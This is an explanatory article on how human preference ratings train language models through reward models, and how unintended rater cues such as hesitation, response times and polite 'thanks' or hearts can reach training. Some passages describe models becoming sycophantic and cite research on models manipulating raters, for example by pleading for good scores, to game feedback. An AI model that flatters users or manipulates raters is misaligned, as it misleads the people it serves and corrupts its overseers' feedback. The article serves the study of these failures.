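# Unintended rater cues and their influence on language models trained on human preferences

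## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user of a chat product, reads one answer or two side by side and records an opinion. The system stores this opinion as a label, such as "A preferred to B", a score or a thumbs-up. A training program then adjusts the model so that it writes more of what raters rated well.

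A rating session also produces unintended rater cues, such as when a rater hesitates for a minute before choosing or taps a heart mostly to be polite. These cues can affect the stored label or how developers use it. Whether they change a model depends on the steps between the rater's click and the finished system.

### From a prompt to a label

Human ratings are used late in a language model's training. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model learns only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pre-trained, names George W. Bush and then rambles about the governor of Florida and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model that has also gone through the later stages ("post-training"),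 names him, gives his dates in office and stops. Part of that change comes from instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example questions. Ratings are used after that, to train for qualities that people find easier to recognise than to write down.

Suppose a user asks whether her business plan is sound. The model picks its words partly at random, so it can produce several replies to the same question, and two of them form a training pair. Answer A warmly agrees with her, saying the plan looks solid and she should go ahead. Answer B points out that she has set aside no money for the months before the first sale.

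1. The developer has the model write two or more answers to the prompt, here A and B.
2. A rater reads them and records a judgement, say "A is better". Where several raters judge the same pair, the developer usually merges their judgements by majority vote.
3. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to thousands of such labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how well raters would like that answer.
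4. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes fresh answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

From step 3 on, the reward model takes the rater's place, judging answers to prompts she never saw. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for this process, and 31,000 prompts in the last step. Developers often repeat the process several times, because labels help most when they concern answers from a model closely related to the current one. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

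A label records only which of two answers the rater judged better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, and both may be wrong. In the business-plan case, a rater could label A better even if the plan is hopeless. If it is, A is sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied stance when that stance conflicts with the facts or sound judgement.

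It also matters who does the rating. A user who wrote a plan may well enjoy hearing that it is good, while a paid annotator has no stake in it. Lambert's open questions about data collection include whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers, a question he credits to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Separating the two jobs is impractical in a conversation of several turns, because someone else would have to choose each reply before the user could continue.

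### What a rating interface collects

The most common format is the pairwise choice, often with a scale for how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale, which had no midpoint for a tie.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets that show how much the format can vary. In MultiPref, four raters judge each of about 10,000 pairs. They pick an answer or declare a tie, and then mark the preferred answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtract one score from the other to get a preference, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant. A rater who leans a little towards the warm answer, A, would click "A,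 slightly better" in MultiPref. In HelpSteer2 she might give A a 4 and B a 3, or give both a 4, in which case her scores wouldn't show her preference.

Chat products collect less detailed feedback. Some occasionally show two replies and let the user choose, but more often the user rates a single reply with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji such as a heart. A thumbs-up on answer A doesn't show how the user would have rated answer B. Some training algorithms can use these single-reply ratings directly. Lambert cautions that practice varies by application, with some developers training on what users click and others using it only to compare models.

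Much of this detail is discarded before training starts. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce every graded judgement to "chosen" and "rejected", so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. Individual raters' votes can also be merged into a single label. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 first appeared with only merged labels, and Zhang and colleagues later released the separate judgements.

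Anthropic's early tool also had room for notes and for a rating of the whole conversation. An interface can also log data without asking the rater for it. Lambert mentions signals that a product can gather this way, such as how long a page stays open, whether the user closes the tab and whether she asks the same question again. A rating tool could just as easily store the seconds between the display of the answers and the click, any changes to the choice before the rater submits it, and an identifier for the rater. A developer who wants to drop careless raters needs some identifier to tell them apart. How many companies keep the other data is not public. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

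### From labels to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave these chances the same.

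Training uses the formula to estimate the scores from the raters' known choices. Engineers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to a language model, which turns the text into a single number. For each labelled pair, they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If A currently scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picked A and 1.31 when the rater picked B. The training program then adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

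Suppose 100 raters judge the business-plan answers and 73 of them choose A. At a gap of 1, each vote for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27, and each vote for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. Since 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The calculation uses only the vote count, so the fitted gap is the same whether all 73 found A more useful or a third of them chose it simply because they thought B was unkind.

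Real datasets do not have 100 votes on one pair, so the reward model has to learn from patterns in the text across many prompts. If raters tend to prefer warm answers to critical ones on questions about business plans, cover letters and first novels, warmth will raise the score of an answer on a subject that no rater has judged. This generalization makes a reward model useful, but it can also extend a habit of the raters to cases very different from those in which they showed it.

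Developers can try to preserve information about how strongly a rater preferred one response over another. For Llama 2, Meta changed the training penalty so that a stronger preference required a wider gap between the two responses' scores. It dropped this change for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk as it scaled up the data.

### From scores to behaviour

With a reward model in hand, the developer could tell the optimiser to make the average score as high as possible. This goes wrong in practice, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want and a policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model:

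average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It equals zero when the two agree. The number λ sets the price. (Lambert writes it as β; Shapira and colleagues use β for 1/λ, so a large β means a weak penalty in their paper and a strong one in his.)

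For the business plan, suppose that the starting model writes A and B equally often and that A scores 1 point more. A policy that writes A nine times in ten gains 0.4 in average score, and its KL divergence is about 0.37. With λ at 1, the penalty cancels nearly the whole gain, and a smaller shift towards A would give a better result. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is below 0.04, and shifting further towards A would improve the result. A small λ thus allows strong optimisation, which can turn a slight difference in scores into a large difference in how often the model writes each answer.

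Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy, which takes less compute than training it. The system draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N has a similar effect to reducing λ, because it selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, a technique called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 answers or more per prompt.

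Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each answer's score with λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

### What part human ratings still play

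In 2022, this stage relied almost entirely on human ratings. It now also uses AI feedback and verifiable rewards. In AI feedback, a language model compares answers in place of a human rater, sometimes using a list of written principles or a checklist for the particular prompt. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code, but no such program exists for qualities like the tone of a reply to a nervous founder.

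Recent papers still describe human feedback as important in training language models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, notes the growing share of synthetic data made from written specifications but still gives human feedback a central role. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and criticizes how little they disclose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant method for fitting models to human preferences. These are background remarks in papers on other topics, and none is based on a count of which providers use which training data.

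Lambert has trained several open models, and his book reached a new edition in September 2026. He describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, and the main one for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Open projects have mostly switched from human preference labels to labels from AI judges, largely because of price. A human label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Leading companies, by Lambert's account, still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so human ratings probably matter most in their models. Outsiders know the least about these models, and the companies have a competitive reason to say little about the data. Lambert considers the exact balance between human and AI labels in the newest models unknown.

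Lambert also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The claim about human labels holds only to the extent that stray influences push raters in different directions. His own chapter on data collection lists sycophancy and a preference for long answers among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model.

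## What counts as an unintended cue, and how it can reach the model

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. He also seemed able to read, spell, tell the time and pick the wrong note out of a chord. An official commission looked for tricks and found none.

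The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests on the horse, reported in *Clever Hans*, in which he varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, Hans got 8% of 49 tests right if nobody present could see the number and 98% of 42 right if the questioner knew it. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total.

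Pfungst also varied whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of 56 tests correctly when the questioner was in view and 6% of 35 when he was not. In 11 more tests, it was unclear what Hans had seen. Von Osten had at first supplied smaller blinders, and with those more than a third of the tests were doubtful because Hans kept trying to peer over the edge. Hans answered 72% of the doubtful ones correctly. Counting them as blind tests, as von Osten did, would have suggested that Hans did not need to see anybody.

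Hans was watching the questioner's posture. People leaned forward a little to look at his hoof, which started him tapping. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked slightly upwards, which stopped him. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans tapped 20.

The questioners did not know they were giving signals. Pfungst later took the horse's role in a Berlin laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two gave the same kind of involuntary signal, a movement that rarely reached a millimetre. In related tests, even people who knew about such movements found them hard to suppress.

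In the observer-expectancy effect, an experimenter's expectations change how the subject behaves or how the experimenter reads the result. In the 1960s Robert Rosenthal and his colleagues told some students that their laboratory rats had been bred to learn well and others that theirs had been bred to learn badly, though all the rats were picked at random from the same colony. According to *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, every group that believed it had bright rats got better results from them. Dog handlers can have a similar influence. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* describes handlers who give the dog a strong hint by lingering where they know a target lies.

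The usual protection is blinding, which keeps experimenters from knowing which group each subject is in. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) found that life scientists seldom use blinding and that unblinded studies tend to report larger effects.

People who rate a language model's answers give off unintended cues, but the model can't observe them directly. A cue can affect the model only if it gets into the training data.

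### The definition and its limits

An unintended rater cue is anything a rater produces or responds to while rating, other than the requested judgement, that can affect what the system stores or how a developer uses it. A rater might produce a long pause or a polite "thanks", or respond to the order of the answers or the wording of the question. Two common types are approval cues and hesitation cues. An approval cue is a small sign of liking, such as a heart, whose meaning is broader than "this answer is good". A hesitation cue is a sign that a judgement was difficult or weakly held, such as a long response time or a changed choice.

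Random error is different because nothing about the answers or the screen causes it. The rater's finger might slip so that she hits B when she meant A, but over thousands of labels such slips happen in both directions.

A settled opinion isn't a cue either. A rater who thinks founders need blunt advice, and therefore always picks the critical answer, is doing her job. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists some marks of a genuine preference: it tends to last, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what the person actually chooses and fit with her related attitudes. At the other extreme are "non-attitudes", the answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. In between are preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever strikes them at the time, and cues can influence these most. If a rater picks A on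 75% of occasions, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A, unless her choice changes with something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first.

Whether a cue is unintended also depends on the question raters are asked. A user who picks the warmer answer because it flattered her has answered correctly if the interface asks which answer she likes more, but her pleasure is an unintended cue if it asks which is more accurate. Many interfaces ask which answer is more helpful, and as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take this to mean informative, another supportive and another practical. Each could give the same answers again next month. The vague question is enough to explain why they disagree, even if no unintended cue influenced any of them.

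A cue is specific to a particular judgement, unlike a stable rater trait such as reading slowly or giving nearly everything 4 out of 5. If a slow reader takes forty seconds, that may be her normal pace. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to estimate how strong a preference was, and therefore compares a rater's times only with her own other times.

The last related problem is deliberate manipulation by the model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies this problem, in which the model's answer tries to influence the rater, for example by pleading for a good score. Unintended cues don't depend on such a plea, since people pause and say thanks whatever the model writes. The two can combine, though, because if training rewards hearts, answers that ask for hearts will score well.

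A learner can influence the person giving the cues without planning to. In one of Pfungst's laboratory experiments, a subject thought "left" or "right" while Pfungst guessed which from the subject's eye movements. Pfungst showed his guesses by raising his arm for "left" and lowering it for "right". After seven tests, the subject's eyes had begun to move up and down instead of sideways, without the subject noticing.

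### Four routes into training

A cue can change which label the system stores. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", though the facts are identical. What came before an answer can also affect its label. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), online workers trained a software agent with a slider that ran from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock. They tended to react positively to the first step of the final round if the agent had behaved badly before, and negatively otherwise. They were grading improvement, but many training algorithms assume that people grade the act itself.

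It is hard to tell how much such instability affects real labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large change for a filtering step, but inconsistency may not be the cause, because those raters may also hold different opinions from the rest.

A developer can also log the cue and use it to weight or filter labels. In the business-plan example, 73 of the 100 raters chose the warm answer, A. Suppose 40 of those 73 hesitated and the developer counts hesitant votes at half weight. A now has 53 effective votes to B's 27, and the fitted gap between the scores falls from 1 to about 0.67, even though none of the stored labels has changed.

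Some products use the user's reaction itself as the label. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts "love" reactions, and warns that this model, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone. When users react in words, a developer has to turn the words into a score. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model for this, and first has it check whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. The model's instructions exclude thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence. If a developer skips this check, those reactions are used as labels too.

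Finally, the cue can appear in text that the model reads. Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a paragraph, and replies "I said YES or NO only". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains the model on such replies. It computes how likely the model was to write each word of its answer, first without the complaint in the model's input and then with it. Words that the complaint makes less likely get a negative training signal. The complaint is useful feedback, but a message can also express impatience or politeness, and the method does not separate these from the feedback.

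Training a model on what users' feedback says, as well as whether it is positive or negative, doesn't always help. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on feedback from two collections of chat logs. Using the content of the feedback improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

A reward model can also take a cue as input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes putting response times in the reward model's prompt next to the raters' choices, so that the model can distinguish quick choices from slow ones.

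### Four test cases

Suppose a rater sighs while reading answer B but still chooses it because it is better. The rating tool has no microphone and stores the same label it would have stored without the sigh, so the sigh is not an unintended rater cue. If her irritation had made her choose A instead, the irritation would count because it changed the label. In a voice product that transcribed the sigh, the model might read it.

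A rater might pause for 40 seconds before choosing A. If the system keeps only "A preferred to B", the label looks just like one that took two seconds. If the system also logs the time and the developer gives slow choices less weight, the pause is a hesitation cue. But the pause could mean doubt or care, and the time alone isn't enough to distinguish them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse, and recorded what each of 300 people read. Longer reading times went with lower agreement between raters, which fits the idea of a hard choice, but going back to re-read an answer went with higher agreement. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check.

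A user may tap a heart just to end a chat, either because she has what she needs or because she has given up. If the developer trains on hearts, the tap is recorded as a sign that she liked the last reply. If the developer only counts hearts to decide which of two models to release, the tap still affects which model users get, though no reward model has learned from it. Written thanks are no more reliable. One of the simulated users in *Learning through Discernment* says thanks and then asks for the same thing again in other words. A system that scored every "thanks" as a success would record that complaint as praise.

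A click on "slightly better" is hard to classify because the interface offers it as an answer. It is part of the rater's judgement when it is used to measure how much she prefers the response she chose. It becomes a hesitation cue when a developer uses it to infer something she wasn't asked about, such as whether her choice is reliable enough to train on.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of answers personalised with users' own chat histories, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers then dropped the slight preferences and used only the 291 clear ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few judgements it could easily be chance, and it is weak support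 for discarding more than half of the 673 preferences collected.

### Where the comparison with Hans breaks down

Hans could see the questioner's head while he tapped, but a reward model trained on stored labels has no access to the rater's pause or good mood. It can learn only which features of prompts and answers went with them, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that it may settle on a superficial feature, such as length. If raters become more lenient when an answer opens with praise, the reward model can learn to score opening praise highly without any information about the raters' leniency.

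To find out what a cue contributed to a chat model, a developer has to train on different labels, or weight the labels differently, and compare the resulting models. No rater is present when a finished model answers, so hiding the rater would change nothing. With the horse Clever Hans, the cues came during the test itself, so Pfungst could put blinders on him and watch him fail within minutes.

Machine-learning researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for a slightly different problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) applies it to models that rely on shortcuts in their training data instead of the relevant features. The comparison with the horse is close when the shortcut is still present at test time. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports experiments on models trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality, with hints planted in their input. Some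 hints stated the quality, either as a number or in a description of the image's source. While the hints matched the truth, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the correct ones. When the experimenters reversed the hints, the correlation fell to about zero. For models trained with the same hints assigned at random, it stayed above 0.81 throughout.

Even an arbitrary letter, A or B, had some effect, as did an irrelevant repeated sentence. But when the experimenters removed either cue, the models went back to rating about as well as the ones that had never relied on it, whereas Hans could not answer correctly without his cues.

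The comparison with Hans also applies to cues in text. If a reward model's prompt includes response times, the model has evidence of the rater's hesitation when it scores, much as Hans could see the questioner's head. A chat model always has the user's own message as input. If a founder mentions that she has spent two years on her plan, the model can use that remark when it answers, and it may have learned in training that people who write such things prefer encouragement.

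### The argument in five premises

The worry that an unintended cue will shape the finished model's behavior rests on five claims, which must all hold for the same cue. Evidence that raters hesitate, for example, does not show that their hearts distort a reward model. The argument concerns cues that the model never receives as input. If a cue is in the input, the model can respond to it directly, and the third claim is unnecessary.

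1. **The cue occurs.** Raters have to give off the sign, or respond to the influence, in ordinary rating work. Some clearly do: de Langis and colleagues saw re-reading in 54% of trials. For a cue that raters respond to, such as the wording of a question, the test is to vary it at random. If they behave the same way under every wording, this premise is false.

2. **It enters the record.** The cue must change a label, the weight of a label or the text used in training. The unrecorded sigh fails here. The premise is false if the training file, including any weights, would have been identical without the cue.

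3. **It goes with some feature of the answers.** Suppose that A and B are equally good, and that something about the screen adds one point to whichever answer is on the left. If the software puts A on the left half the time, raters choose it in 73% of those cases and 27% of the others. That averages to 50%, and the reward model fits no gap. Now suppose that the extra point goes to the warmer answer. Raters choose A 73% of the time wherever it appears, and the reward model fits a gap of one point in favour of warmth. The premise is false if the cue favours warm and critical answers equally often, and likewise for every other feature that a reward model could pick up from the text.

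4. **It survives pooling.** When developers combine labels, an idiosyncratic cue, whose direction differs from rater to rater, should average out to about zero, while a shared cue pushes many raters the same way. If the tilt towards warm answers shrinks to nothing as the developer adds raters, the premise is false for that cue.

5. **Optimisation strengthens it.** The finished model must show the tilt more strongly than the labels did. To check, a developer could train one policy on labels affected by the cue and another on labels without it, then compare how often each writes warm answers. If the difference doesn't grow as the KL penalty gets weaker, this premise is false. The model could still inherit the tilt at its original size, which would be a smaller problem but still a problem.

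## Hesitation: response times and weak preferences

Psychologists have found that people tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the two seem about equally good. If the same holds for people who compare a chatbot's answers, response times could help a developer tell firm judgements from weak ones. They could also mislead the developer, since long answers or a phone call may slow a rater down.

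### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model explains the link by treating a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards answer A at an average rate of v, which is A's score minus answer B's score, while random noise moves it up and down. The rater chooses A if the total reaches +1/2 first, and B if it reaches −1/2 first. When v is large, the total soon reaches A's boundary. It usually takes longer to reach a boundary when v is near zero, and noise largely determines which one it reaches.

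With these boundaries, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* also uses, the chance P that a rater chooses A is the logistic function of v, just as in the Bradley-Terry model. The drift-diffusion model adds a prediction about time:

mean time = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

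Suppose raters clearly prefer A, with v = 2. They choose A 88% of the time, and their mean response time is 0.190. If v is only 0.2, they choose A 55% of the time, and their mean response time is 0.249. Dividing P − 1/2 by the mean response time recovers v because the tanh cancels. In the first case, 0.381 / 0.190 gives 2, and in the second, 0.050 / 0.249 gives 0.2.

| v | Share choosing A | Mean time |
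|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.249 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.190 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.121 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |

In the model, response time is a poor measure of weak preferences. Between v = 0 and v = 1, the share choosing A rises from 50% to 73%, but the mean response time falls by only 8%. Response time is more useful for strong preferences. Between v = 4 and v = 6, the share hardly changes, while the mean time falls by almost a third.

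Individual times also vary a lot. At v = 0.2, about half of all choices take less than 0.190, which is the average time at v = 2, where the preference is much firmer. One quick click is therefore weak evidence of a firm opinion, even if the model describes raters perfectly.

Real response times also include reading time. If reading adds 0.1 to each choice at v = 2, the mean rises to 0.290, and the calculation gives v as about 1.3 instead of 2. The new mean is longer than the 0.250 for an exact tie with no reading time. A developer who looked only at the raw times would mistake a clear preference between two long answers for a tie between two short ones.

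### What a stored choice leaves out

Suppose one rater immediately picks the warm answer to the business-plan question, and another picks it after a long struggle because she has to pick something. If the system stores only the choice, their labels are identical. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a reward model can still learn something about the strength of preferences from many similar comparisons, because raters choose more consistently when the difference between answers is large. But when most pairs get only one vote, this information is indirect and can be weak.

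Many votes on the same pair may not settle the matter either. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons for an even split. The answers may really be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters seldom notice. Answer B's warning about the months before the first sale could be worth far more to the founder than A's encouragement, but a rater who skims both may not realise it. Xing models this by multiplying the real difference by the rater's attention, β:

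log-odds of choosing the better answer = η + β × (difference in value after careful thought)

The log-odds are the logarithm of P / (1 − P), which in the Bradley-Terry model is the score difference. The term η covers influences other than value, such as a habit of favouring the answer on the left. With η at zero, the better answer gets 55% of the votes whether the difference is 0.2 and β is 1, or the difference is 2 and β is 0.1. More votes can't separate these cases, because the votes depend only on the product of β and the difference. Low attention also makes each label less informative. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better is roughly proportional to 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

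Uneven attention can even put answers in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C because that difference happens to be obvious. The majority is right in every comparison, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores B above A, because the large majority for B over C raises B's score so much.

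Evidence that this affects ratings of language models is limited. Xing examined 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs. No single set of model scores fitted the votes to within chance (p = 0.008), but the misfit was small. Attention may not be the cause, because the votes came from different people judging different prompts.

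Xing used a vision experiment to check whether response times contain information that choices lack. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, far more than the choice did but still very little for any one trial. The task also involved no reading, unlike rating a language model's responses.

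Xing concludes that response times could help separate near-ties from large differences that raters failed to see. In the drift-diffusion model, this works only if inattentive raters also hurry. If inattention slows the build-up of evidence, so that the drift rate v is effectively 0.2 instead of 2, raters make the same choices and take the same time as they would for a near-tie. If inattentive raters instead stop after very little evidence, their votes still split almost evenly, but they vote quickly.

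### Training with response times

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds the drift-diffusion model into the loss used to train a reward model. A simple version would estimate the mean response time for each pair and find the score difference that, multiplied by this time, matches the choices. An estimated time that is 10% too low would then make the score difference 11% too high.

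Their method adds a correction. For each comparison, it squares

Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t

and adjusts r to make the average square as small as possible. Y is +1 if the rater chose A and −1 if she chose B. T is the time she took, t is the estimated mean time for that pair, and r₀ is a rough score difference learned from choices alone. The quantity r is the improved estimate. (They put the boundaries at ±1, which only changes the scale.) If t is too low, T − t is positive on average, and the middle term makes up for most of the error. When t and r₀ are both 10% too low, r comes out only about 1% too high. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

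Sawarni and colleagues expect response times to help most where preferences are strong, because nearly everyone makes the same choice there and more choices add little information. They show that, for simple linear scores, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially.

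In one set of tests with simulated raters, they generated random scoring functions and 2,000 comparisons, and varied how much evidence the raters needed before choosing. With the evidence boundaries at ±2.5, the mean squared error of the scores was 20.2 using choices alone and 10.1 using their method. Regret, the value lost by picking whichever option had the higher estimated score, fell from 0.376 to 0.309. The method improved the estimated size of the differences much more than it improved the decisions.

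Sawarni and colleagues also used a real collection of prompts and generated images, but an automatic scorer replaced human raters and the response times were again simulated. All the response times therefore followed the model that the method assumes, so these results can't show whether the method suits human raters.

Reading time is still a problem. Sawarni and colleagues note that it may depend on the text, but their claim that an error in estimating it has only a second-order effect looks too strong. If both T and t include an unnoticed 0.1 of reading time, it cancels in T − t, so the correction can't remove it. The preference with v = 2 would still come out at about 1.3.

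ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, makes the weaker assumption that, within one rater's work, quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. It sorts each rater's comparisons from quickest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the quicker ones a larger gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A fixed gap of zero at the end of the ranking trains the model to score each chosen answer above the rejected one. Because only the order matters, a long break in the middle of a comparison moves it to the bottom of the rater's ranking, and a longer break has no further effect.

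Simulations show that response times can make predictions less accurate when raters are compared with one another rather than only with themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues generated datasets of 50 comparisons from five groups that worked at very different speeds. In the version with noisy choices and times, ordinary Bradley-Terry training predicted 76.9% of new choices correctly, and ResponseRank predicted 80.8%. When the researchers ranked all the groups together, accuracy fell to 71.0%, which was worse than using no response times. When a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times, ResponseRank's advantage was smaller, at 77.7% against 76.3%.

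The researchers then applied ResponseRank to the chatbot comparisons in MultiPref, where response times did poorly even with comparisons grouped by length. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's procedure may explain this. Raters also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and give reasons, which may have obscured how long they spent choosing.

Agreement between raters worked better than response times. When ResponseRank used agreement, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than with standard training on RewardBench 2, a test that uses material from outside MultiPref, and it matched the standard result with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement requires several judgements of each pair, and raters can disagree because their tastes differ, even when none of them hesitated. Using the raters' own "slight" and "clear" marks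 added only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses response times, along with a few past choices, to adapt to a new kind of rater. It argues that choices alone are not enough for this, even in unlimited numbers. But the proof covers only a simplified network that applies one fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary logistic regression could learn the rater's preferences from enough varied comparisons, so the proof shows a limit of that network rather than of choices in general. The argument for using response times also relies on averaging over many raters with the same preferences, whereas real datasets usually have only a few raters per pair.

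In a simulation with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using response times raised accuracy for new kinds of raters from 69.4% to 87.5%. It slightly lowered accuracy for familiar kinds, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

The paper also tested real response times from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. For new people, after 16 example choices, predictions were right 70.5% of the time with response times and 63.1% without. This is better evidence than a simulation, but each option was just two foods that participants had already rated. A rater who compares chatbot answers has to read both and may need to check their claims.

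### Asking raters to choose again

A developer can also look for weak preferences by asking the same people twice. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could not see their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of the 75 cases. The rate was 58.6% when they had first marked the answer "slightly better" and 73.9% when they had marked it "much better".

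These repeat rates suggest that even strong preferences are uncertain. If a rater independently picks A with probability P each time, she picks the same answer twice with probability P² + (1 − P)². A repeat rate of 73.9% corresponds to a P of about 85%, and 58.6% to about 71%. By this estimate, even a "much better" answer would lose about 15% of the time. That is probably too pessimistic, because the study counted a tie the second time as a failure to repeat the preference. Some participants may also have changed their minds for good reasons.

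Unlike response times, ratings of preference strength don't automatically make a preference look weak when the answers are long. But raters have to judge their own certainty, and Kaufmann and colleagues consider such self-reports noisy.

### Should developers log hesitation?

The best argument for logging response times is that they take almost no effort to record and are available even when only one person judges a pair. Some evidence also suggests that they reflect difficulty in reading tasks, since de Langis and colleagues found that raters agreed less where they read for longer. A developer needs the times to find out whether this holds for her own data.

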